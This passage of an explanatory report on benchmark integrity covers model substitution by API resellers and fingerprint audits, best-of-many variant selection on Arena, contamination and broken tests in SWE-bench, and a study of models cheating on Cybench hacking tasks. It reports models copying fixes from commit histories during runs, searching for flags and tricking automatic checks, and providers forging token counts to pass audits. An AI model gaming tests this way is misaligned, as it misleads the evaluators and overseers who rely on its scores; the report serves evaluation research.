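| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 in two of three runs | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B, then Grok 4.5 | Unresolved |

The Llama 4 Maverick case is convincing because three kinds of evidence agree. The endpoint's answers resembled those of 90 other models more than they resembled Maverick's. It said it was Gemma 4 in two of the three times it was asked its name. It also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three messages, the same as Gemma 4, while Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The token counts matter most because they do not depend on how the model describes itself. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary calls to Maverick on OpenRouter returned this endpoint's token counts. The provider replied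 that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

The Mistral endpoint belongs to the model's developer. Parikh could not tell whether it was serving a newer release under the older name or the right weights with a fixed, hidden 12-token text in front of each message.

An endpoint can fail an equality test and still have the fingerprint of the model it claims to serve. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and found 22 that differed, but 18 of these still matched the claimed model better than any other model. Hidden text in front of the messages can cause such differences. In AgentProv, a study Parikh cites, adding a system prompt made model equality testing reject genuine models 67% of the time.

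A provider cannot single out test queries if the auditor sends none. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML 2026), Kim and Lee studied how much an auditor can learn from existing traffic without choosing the prompts. They tested 182 variants from six model families and asked whether each was a descendant of a known model. Their method needs the API to return each token with the log-probability the model gave it. It achieved an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00, which is the probability that it ranks a true descendant above a model that is not one, so guessing would score 0.5. The decoys were models from the same family, which made the test harder.

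The method could not determine which descendant of a model was running, and a hostile system prompt defeated it. The signal disappeared without the log-probabilities, although comparing texts still worked if the auditor knew the prompts. Kim and Lee recommend using passive evidence for screening, not as proof. The inability to identify the descendant matters most for a leaderboard, because the dispute is often about which of several variants of one model the provider entered.

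### What audits of resellers have found

The highest published rates of failed identity checks come from shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to proprietary models, often in countries where the developer does not sell it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested three more closely, buying access to eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

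LLMmap is a tool that identifies a model by sending it a few specially designed questions and finding the closest match in a database. When it was used to test 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one being sold. Another three matched the right model, but the match was unusually weak. Two of the services sold a model as GPT-5 that looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

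Zhang and colleagues checked their tools on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. A 3% false alarm rate would produce, on average, fewer than one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints, so error alone is very unlikely to account for eleven. Still, some of the eleven are mild cases that matched a neighbouring version, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers make claims about identity only for these three services, not for the other 14.

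The researchers found that a service can pass their identity check and still perform badly. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish why. They also found that a substitute can score almost the same as the original on some tests. One reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. On the science test GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.61%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.44%. Anyone who had checked only GPQA would probably have missed the difference.

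### Audits of anonymous models

Labs sometimes release models under a codename before announcing them, and outsiders have tried to work out whose they are. This is harder than checking a reseller's claim about which model it serves, because the provider makes no claim to test and is hiding the answer. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes a method that relies mainly on how the service is set up, since a provider can train a model not to reveal its name.

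The test case was Ox Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 with no named developer. Users made about 300 attempts to get it to identify itself, and none produced a credible answer. Xi's method has four stages:

1. Recover the specifications published at launch from web archives, because providers may change them later.
2. Compare them with the platform's catalogue. Of 422 models, six had the same limits on input and output length, and one of those also had the same reasoning settings and accepted the same types of input.
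3. Compare token counts. If two services use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and each adds a fixed hidden prompt, their counts for any message differ by a constant.
4. Check the result against the model's behaviour.

The token counts for Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, differed by 75 on short questions and on long texts in Chinese and English. The long texts were essential because three unrelated models also showed constant or nearly constant differences on short questions, and only longer texts showed that this was a coincidence. By 23 August the evidence pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and three days later Zhipu AI announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

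This was a real prediction, though Xi relied on dated measurement files instead of depositing it with an outside party. It identified only the family and version line, not the variant. Xi also checked the use of published specifications on ten earlier releases whose identities were known. Seven matched exactly, two differed slightly, one matched in part, and none pointed to the wrong company. Those ten cases test whether launch specifications are truthful, not whether the whole method can identify a hidden model. When the evidence is insufficient, the method returns "cannot attribute" instead of the nearest guess.

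Token counts cannot prove which model answered, because models of different designs can share a tokenizer, as GLM-5.3-Flash does with earlier GLM models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) separates the practical label "same family" from actual descent, which an API cannot show. The provider also reports the counts and can forge them. Xi tried this by serving a Kimi model with token counts altered to look like GLM's. The model passed the token test as GLM, and only the questions about behaviour flagged a problem. A model trained to hide its identity might have passed those as well.

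### When an honest provider changes the system

The same name can refer to different systems over time, even when no one intends to deceive. Ristea and Mavroudis cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the name stayed the same throughout. Anyone who tested GPT-4o that week measured a system that OpenAI soon stopped offering under that name.

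To find out how often the systems behind model names change, researchers studied a code that OpenAI's API returned with each answer to identify the server configuration that produced it. From March to May 2026, they sent the same prompt repeatedly from one account with fixed settings, collecting 69,600 codes for six model names. Requests to GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 7.2% of answers. Dated versions, which customers use because they are supposed to stay fixed, also varied. The most stable, a GPT-4o version from May 2024, returned 37 codes.

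These numbers do not mean that OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4.1 more than 200 times. The company does not document exactly what the code covers, and a different server or a software update could change it without changing the answers. Evaluators can't tell a harmless change from an important one. OpenAI has since marked the code as obsolete and left it out of its newer API.

Ordinary variation also makes a dishonest provider harder to detect. In Bruckner's data, the typical distance between two samples of the same model was 0.140, or 0.227 when the samples came from different providers. The typical distance between different models was 0.463. But in 10 of 34 cases, two providers of the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. An auditor who sets the threshold high enough to accept all honest providers will therefore also accept some substitutes.

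### Does it matter if fingerprinting works in practice?

Fingerprinting has a good record, which is the main objection to giving the indistinguishability argument much weight. A perfect adversary may be possible in theory, but auditors have easily caught the adversaries they have met so far. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* looked for derived models among more than 600 small open models. Of those it flagged, 90% to 95% were derived, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived ones. Parikh identified all ten models in a blinded test on a second platform and found a real substitution in an audit that cost $7.20.

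This is a good reason to run such audits, but their record comes mostly from providers with no reason to expect a test. Bruckner distinguishes providers who swap models without looking at the traffic, those who recognise known test questions and send them to the genuine model, and those who train a cheaper model to imitate the genuine one. The first kind is easy to catch. To catch the second, Bruckner proposes endlessly rewording everyday questions, but leaves testing this to future work. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret, but does not test how well the method works against a provider that knows the questions.

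Bruckner argues that imitation would save a cheater nothing, because a model that matches another on arbitrary everyday questions is practically the same model. But an auditor can ask only a limited number of questions. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that cheaply retrained weak models consistently passed as stronger ones in several fingerprint checks.

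Bruckner's argument also assumes a provider that wants to save money and can't tell who is asking. But a lab that wanted a higher rank would already have the stronger system and know which requests come from the leaderboard. It would not need to imitate anything, because it could route those requests to the stronger system, and a fingerprint test by the leaderboard would find a perfect match.

These audits of resellers give no evidence either way about whether frontier labs switch models for leaderboards, because none of them compared the answers a lab gives to a leaderboard with the answers it gives to customers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used the labs' official APIs as the reference for genuine answers, so they had to assume that the labs were honest and could not test it. Labs also have different incentives from resellers. A reseller profits by passing off a cheap model as an expensive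 one, and the individuals who run most of the shadow APIs do not disclose who they are. A lab sells its own model under its own name and has a reputation to lose.

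## How publishing the best of many tests raises a score

A lab can raise its score without switching models or breaking a leaderboard's rules, by running many tests and publishing only the best results. Selective reporting means publishing favourable results while withholding others from the same set of tests. A lab can choose among:

- variants, by testing several versions of a model and publishing the rating of the best one
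- test settings, by running one model with several prompts, harnesses or effort levels and publishing the best run
- benchmarks, by running one model on many tests and publishing those on which it does well

Choosing among variants is the best documented of these, and the statistics behind it also apply to settings.

### The best of several equal variants

Suppose a lab enters N equally good variants, each with a true rating of μ. Their measured ratings will still differ by chance. Let s be the standard error of each rating.

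With two variants, the higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is as likely to be too low as too high, but adding half the gap always raises the result. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the gap averages 1.13s, so the higher rating is too high by about 0.56s on average.

For any number of variants, let F(x) be the probability that one measured rating falls below x. All N of them fall below x with probability F(x)^N, and the expected excess of the best rating is

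E[best] − μ = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Singh and colleagues use this formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* to prove that the best rating is too high on average whenever there are at least two variants and chance plays any part. A probability between 0 and 1 gets smaller when multiplied by itself, so the difference inside the integral is positive. With normally distributed errors, the result simplifies to

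E[best] = μ + s × c

where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

With about 1,200 votes on Arena, a variant's score has a standard error of 10 points. At that error, the highest-scoring of 10 equally good variants will look about 15 points better than it is, the highest of 27 about 20 points and the highest of 50 about 22 points. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants.

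The confidence interval does not account for this. Normally, a 95% interval lies entirely above the true rating 2.5% of the time. With 27 equally good variants, the chance that the highest-scoring one's interval lies entirely above its true rating is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%.

### When the variants really differ

In practice, variants differ in their training data or settings, so some are better than others. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the measurement error is still 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will look about 2.0 × 18 = 36 points better than the average variant.

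Part of that lead is real, because a variant can come first by being better as well as by being lucky. The real share is the variance in true ratings divided by the total variance, which is 225/325, or 69%. So about 25 of the 36 points are real and 11 are luck. If the lab retested the winner with new votes, the winner's rating would fall by about 11 points on average.

| Variants tested | Equal variants: luck | Differing variants: real gain | Differing variants: luck |
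|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 19 | 9 |
| 27 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
| 50 | 22 | 28 | 12 |

All figures are in rating points. The measurement error is 10, and the true spread among the differing variants is 15. Luck adds less to the top score when the variants differ, because their real differences have more effect on which one comes first.

### Private testing on Arena

Most of what outsiders know about the use of this strategy comes from Singh and colleagues, who examined 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena leaves private variants out of the data it releases, so the researchers used a script to find them. From January to March 2025, the script ran about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. In each battle, it prompted both models to identify themselves and then voted for a tie. Arena discards votes cast after a model reveals its identity,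 so the script should not have affected the ranking.

The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Six other companies had one or two each, and Cohere had four, which it entered for this study. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

A model's statement about who made it is weak evidence. Some of Arena's experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. They attributed two of the 27 variants to Meta on the basis of a single answer each. But 17 of the 27 named Meta or its Llama models at least ten times, and the researchers left 14 other models unattributed because they could not identify them. Arena's published reply did not dispute the count. Arena also confirmed that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4, according to 404 Media's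 *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The count of 27 is therefore probably about right, though it could be too low because the script covered only a sample of battles.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The Cohere researchers began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their own models less often than proprietary ones, and Arena was defending its main product.

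Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about who could test models privately. They found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew they could enter several variants. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not say so explicitly.

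The researchers never saw the ratings of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Arena and Meta can calculate how much Meta gained by choosing among them. The formula can still estimate the contribution of luck. If each variant received 3,000 votes, the measurement error would be about 6.3 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 13 points. The experimental Maverick scored about 144 points above the public one. If the public version was a typical variant, selection alone would produce that gap only if the variants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 72 points. Meta's customisation for human voters is a much better explanation for most of the gap.

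### Two experiments with Aya Vision

To measure the benefit directly, Singh and colleagues entered versions of Cohere's Aya Vision models on the image leaderboard in March 2025. One pair was the identical copies described earlier, and the other was two different variants of a larger model, both finalists in Cohere's internal selection. The numbers after each ± sign are the distances to the two ends of the 95% interval.

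| Model | Higher rating | Lower rating | Gap | Models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, identical copies | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya Vision 32B, different variants | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. (Its reply gives slightly different figures, 1069 and 1054.) Each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the gap between them has a standard error of about 15, and identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four.

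A lab can exploit noise by entering the same model twice and publishing the higher rating. If it always did this, it would gain about 6 points on average. The researchers entered only two copies because they did not want to take up too much of the voters' time, and they could not have measured this gain precisely from one pair.

The gap between the different variants is harder to attribute to chance. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but overlap is a crude test. The gap is 38 points, with a standard error of about 17, and two equal models would score at least that far apart only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably did prefer one variant, although the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points. Cohere's internal tests had shown each variant slightly ahead on different benchmarks. A lab that has to choose between two such variants can use Arena votes to pick the one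 that will rank higher.

### How large is the gain?

The study's most widely reported figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, comes from a simulation and is not reliable. The paper gives that figure in a summary, but its detailed description of the simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants. By the formula, a gain of 100 from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the measured ratings, while a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires about 27, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation. When Singh and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, neither the abstract nor the text of their slides gave a size for the simulated gain.

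Arena criticized the 100-point figure in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that the simulation drew ratings from normal distributions with a mean of 1200 and that the choice of variance determined the result. The formula supports this objection, since the gain is proportional to the assumed standard deviation. The later version of the paper simulates individual battles and calculates ratings from them with the Bradley-Terry model, but this still requires an assumption about how much the variants differ.

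The 38-point gap between the two Aya Vision 32B variants provides a rough check. After subtracting measurement error, it suggests a true spread of about 24 points. That would fit the 50-point figure much better than the 100-point one, but a single pair is very weak evidence about the spread at Cohere, and even weaker evidence about other labs.

Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real votes, and reported a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula gives 6.3 × 2.25, or about 14 points. Ties may explain the difference, because a tie adds less noise than a win or a loss. If a third of the votes were ties, the expected gain would be just under 12 points.

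In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case. They replace c with √(2 ln N), an approximation that is accurate only for very large N. For 50 variants, it gives 2.80 instead of the exact 2.25. With this corrected, the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds in an extreme case, between 10 and 15 points.

A gain of 11 points matters little to users, because a model with an 11-point lead would win only 51.6% of votes against the lower-rated model. It can still change the order at the top, where Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking of the leading models on Chatbot Arena and similar platforms. In one case, removing 0.003% of the votes, or 3 in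 every 100,000, was enough. This is a worst case, because they picked the votes that mattered most. Removing the same number at random would rarely change the ranking.

### What fresh votes can correct

Arena's main defence is that the bias disappears as new users vote. This is true of the part that comes from luck. New votes were not used in the earlier selection, so their errors are as likely to lower the rating as to raise it.

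How quickly the luck disappears depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If Arena calculated the rating only from votes cast after the selection, the luck would be gone at once. If it pools n₀ votes from private testing with n₁ new ones, about n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of the luck remains. For example, if luck added 11 points to a rating based on 3,000 private votes, about 5.5 of those points would remain after 3,000 new votes and about 1 after 27,000.

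After the dispute, LMArena (2025) added a rule that if a provider has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the published score is labeled "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes. If those votes are pooled with 3,000 private votes, 60% of the luck would remain when the label comes off, or 6.6 of the 11 points. A lab that tests exactly 10 variants avoids the label but still gains about two thirds as much from luck as a lab that tests 50, because the first few variants contribute most of the gain.

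New votes do not remove the real part of the gain. In the example with 27 differing variants, the winner's rating would settle about 25 points above the average variant, however many people voted. Singh and colleagues therefore write that selection bias does not vanish. The *Feedback on Figure 7* note replies that the simulation confuses real differences between variants with random error, and that helping a lab find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". (According to The Decoder, Arena had first made nearly the opposite objection, that the simulation unrealistically treats all variants as equally strong.)

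They use "bias" for two different quantities. Arena is right that the rating is an unbiased estimate of how good the published variant is once enough new votes have come in. If the lab also sells that variant, customers benefit from the selection. But the rating still overestimates how good the lab's models typically are, which matters when people use a leaderboard to compare labs.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the provider with the weaker of two model families takes the lead by publishing the best of several variants. The same happens with the earlier numbers if lab A's variants are on average 15 points worse than lab B's, and lab A publishes the best of its 27 while lab B enters one typical variant. Lab A will appear 21 points ahead at first (36 − 15) and will still be 10 points ahead after unlimited new votes (25 − 15). The ranking of the two published models is then correct,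 but lab A leads because it made 27 attempts and lab B made one.

Even the real gain is a gain in votes, which is narrower than a gain in quality. If some variants write in a style that voters like, as the experimental Maverick did, choosing by votes will favour them even if their answers are no more accurate. The chosen variant will keep doing well in new votes, because new voters have the same tastes. Private testing also gives the lab users' questions and some of their votes, which it can use in training.

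### Models that Arena stopped testing

Results can also be missing because the operator stopped collecting them. Singh and colleagues report that 205 of the 243 public models had been "silently deprecated", while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. At least nine models must be in both groups, since the two counts total 252. They counted a model as silently deprecated if it had averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, so some of these models may still have appeared occasionally. Part of the drop in battles follows from Arena's stated practice of showing new and highly ranked models more often.

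Official and silent retirement together affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of models with downloadable weights under restrictive licences, and 89% of fully open-source ones.

A retired model keeps its old rating, which can become misleading if people start asking different questions. Questions on Arena did change, with the share of conversations in English falling from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. To show the effect on ratings, the researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model D beat model B only 10% of the time on one kind but 80% of the time on the other. The first 1,000 battles consisted mostly of the tasks that D was bad at, and the next 1,000 mostly of the tasks it was good at. When the researchers retired D after the first 1,000 battles, it missed most of the tasks it was good at. As a result, D and A were rated too low, and B and C too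 high.

This example shows how retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's. The researchers invented the win rates, and few real models would improve from 10% to 80% against the same opponent. Arena accepted that it should mark retired models more clearly, and LMArena promised in its May 2025 policy to publish a list of them from 15 June. Readers can use the list to see which ratings are out of date, but it does not correct those ratings.

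### Choosing among test settings

With ordinary benchmarks, a lab that has only one model can still choose how to test it. The harness alone can make a large difference. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites a result in which SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, raised the score of the same GPT-4 Turbo model by 10.7 percentage points. The lab can also vary the system prompt, the time limit, the number of retries and the treatment of runs that crash.

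As with variants, the best setting wins partly on merit and partly by luck. If five settings are equally good and each run has a standard error of 1 point, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average. The lab can remove this bias by rerunning the winning setting and publishing only the second result, just as an operator can rate a model on new votes alone.

The real part of the gain is legitimate if customers can use the same setting and the lab says which one it used. When Artificial Analysis published a score for Claude Fable 5.1 at each of its five effort levels, readers could see the highest score and the effort level that produced it. A score obtained with a private harness or a time limit that customers don't get describes a system they can't use.

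The launch announcements of September 2026 show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. In a single week, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models and reported results on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Marie collected the scores:

| Model | Provider | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
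| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

The labs tested their own models under conditions that they only partly disclosed and that sometimes differed considerably, so the four scores are not a controlled comparison. Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is 1.3 points, about as much as a lab could gain by luck from trying five equal settings in the example above. That does not mean Meta did so, but a reader would need to know how many settings each lab tried before treating the lead as real.

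The labs also took many of their rivals' scores from other sources. According to Marie, Google said that results for other companies' models were the providers' own unless otherwise noted, and that its DeepSWE comparisons came from a public leaderboard run by DataCurve. Meta said it selected comparison scores from its own tests, official leaderboards or the providers' announcements. OpenAI's table had the same four consecutive scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the same three consecutive scores on Humanity's Last Exam as Anthropic's. Marie considers this strong evidence of copying, and independent tests would be very unlikely to produce seven identical scores.

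Copying a rival's published score is acceptable if the source is clear and the test was the same. Marie objects that labs treat the two sides of such a comparison differently. A lab may run a fresh test of its new model, search for the best configuration, and use the latest harness and the highest effort setting, while using older or lower-effort results for its rivals. The lab may then be comparing the best of many runs with a single run.

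Some of the scores for the same model differ widely from one announcement to another:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Differences of more than 20 points on AutomationBench are too large to be luck. Marie suggests that the labs used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules. A lab could make its own model look better by choosing the lowest available figure for each rival. These examples do not show Meta doing this. Meta reported a lower score for Opus 5 than Anthropic did on OSWorld 2.0, but much higher scores for both models on AutomationBench.

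Anthropic's and Meta's tables both put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, by 7.3 and 3.6 points respectively. But a reader who compared Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's score for Opus 5 would wrongly put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by almost 20 points. The order of two models within one table can therefore be more trustworthy than a comparison across tables, provided that the lab tested both models in the same way.

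### Choosing among benchmarks

A lab can mislead by leaving out some benchmarks, even if every score it publishes is accurate. Suppose a lab's model and another model are equally good overall, and each has a 50% chance of leading on any given benchmark. If the lab runs both on 20 benchmarks, its model should lead on about 10, and has a more than 99% chance of leading on at least five. By publishing only five benchmarks on which its model leads, the lab can make it look better at everything.

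The apparent lead can also be substantial. If the differences between the two models are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, the lab's model leads by an average of about 3.2 points on the benchmarks it wins. If these differences are real, repeating the tests would not reveal the problem, because the model is better on the published benchmarks, but readers would be misled if they concluded that it is better in general.

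Nobody can detect this from a launch table alone, since the table contains only the benchmarks the lab chose to include. The September 2026 announcements therefore give no evidence either way about what the labs left out. A lab may also have good reasons to omit a benchmark, such as one that has faulty questions or tests something the model is not meant to do.

An outside evaluator who fixes the list of tests in advance takes this choice away from the provider. Artificial Analysis does this with its Intelligence Index, which scores each model on every component, including those it does badly on. The evaluator's choice of tests, like any other, favours some models, but the provider can't change it after seeing the results.

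## Whether a correct answer shows ability

Even if a lab tests the model it sells and publishes every result, a correct answer does not always show that the model can do that kind of task. A model can get one in four ways:

- by solving the task
- by recalling the answer, or part of it, from its training data
- by using what it learned from training on very similar questions
- by finding the solution, or tricking the automatic check, while the test is running

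If the task is to fix a bug, all four can produce the same code. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as the training data, the model's results on new questions or a log of what it did during the run.

Responsibility differs too. Labs train on huge amounts of public text and code, so a model may recall an answer without anyone having intended it. Training on similar questions is usually a lab's decision, and often a legitimate one. Cheating during a test is the model's behaviour, which the lab may not want or know about. The US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that what matters for a measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

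### Recalled answers and faulty tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The programming benchmark SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, and anyone can read the original fixes online. For each task, the model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests the model was not shown, to check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

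The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had many faulty tasks. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems. Scores on this test became standard in launch announcements.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and recalled answers.

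The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was a test that required the fix to be written in one particular way. For example, one task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features missing from the task description.

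To look for recalled answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task. GPT-5 was given the original fix and could change its approach over 15 turns. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. Each of the three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix with its exact line numbers.

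This proves that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI did not publish how many answers they had seen, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. The evidence also does not show that any lab trained on the benchmark deliberately, because the projects in it are popular software and many labs train on such code.

Overly strict tests lower scores and recalled answers raise them, but together they favour models that remember the answers. If a test requires a name that the description leaves out, a model that works only from the description will almost always fail, while one that remembers the original fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an unmentioned parameter called "edit_only", and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If all 82 faulty tasks were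 impossible without such knowledge, the highest score a model could reach by skill alone would be 83.6%. The best models already score near 81%, so another point or two could come from memory as easily as from skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended that labs switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of recall there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* gives the date of the withdrawal as 8 July 2026.

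OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI gave faulty tasks, not leaked answers, as its reason for withdrawing the recommendation.

Most of the faults lower scores by making correct fixes fail. The exception is tests that check too little, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. About 25% of the tasks (34.1 minus 9.4) therefore have faults that should make a correct fix fail, so a model that worked only from the descriptions should score at most about 75%. The agents' lower counts give a limit of about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it apparently passed some tasks whose tests require things that the description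 omits or contradicts.

A model that solves a broken task may have guessed the answer from the surrounding code, since a broken task isn't always impossible. It may also have remembered the fix or copied it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Those models found the answers during the run, so removing the benchmark from their training data would not have prevented the copying.

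A simple formula shows how much recall can add to a score. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share c of the tasks and solves a share a of the others. Its score is

S = c + (1 − c)a

Suppose a model can solve a share a of a benchmark's tasks and has memorized the answers to a share c. If the memorized tasks are as hard for it as the rest, memorization adds c(1 − a) to its score. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks and has memorized 10% of the answers scores 64%. A model that can solve 90% and has memorized the same 10% scores 91%, because it would have solved most of the memorized tasks anyway.

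### Practice on similar questions

A model can also raise its score on a test by training on similar questions, even if none of them are on the test. Students do the same with past exam papers, and some of what they learn is useful outside the exam.

Singh and colleagues measured this effect by training versions of one model on different mixtures of data and testing them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of difficult requests from Arena users. As the share of Arena data in training rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. By the rating formula, that is a gain of about 205 points against the same opponent.

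Arena objected that ArenaHard, unlike its leaderboard, is a static test judged by an AI model. This is a good reason not to expect a 205-point gain on Arena, because the training may have taught the model a writing style that the AI judge prefers more than people do. But the requests in ArenaHard come from Arena, so the experiment is still fair evidence that training on Arena data helps with that kind of request. Human votes on the same models would show how much it helps.

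Providers do not have equal access to this material. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A provider that serves its own model collects requests by taking part, and it collects more if it enters many variants or if Arena shows its models often.

These shares show only what the companies could have trained on. Labs rarely publish their training mixtures, and a mixture that is 70% Arena data probably contains far more of it than any lab would use. A lab may also have a good reason to train on such requests, because they are a large sample of what people ask, and users benefit if the model gets better at answering them. The ranking becomes misleading when readers mistake a lead that came from better access to practice material for greater general ability.

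### Cheating during the run

Models that can use tools have more ways to cheat than models that only answer questions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, examined this using 23 tasks from Cybench. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges where the goal is to exploit a weakness in a program and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The tasks came from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and people had since published solutions to such challenges online.

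The researchers gave 22 models from seven providers the same harness, including a web search tool, and up to 30 minutes per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models, checked every log for cheating. A program then searched the logs for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Models could look up general hacking techniques, but searching for the solution to the challenge or looking for the flag in the test system's files counted as cheating.

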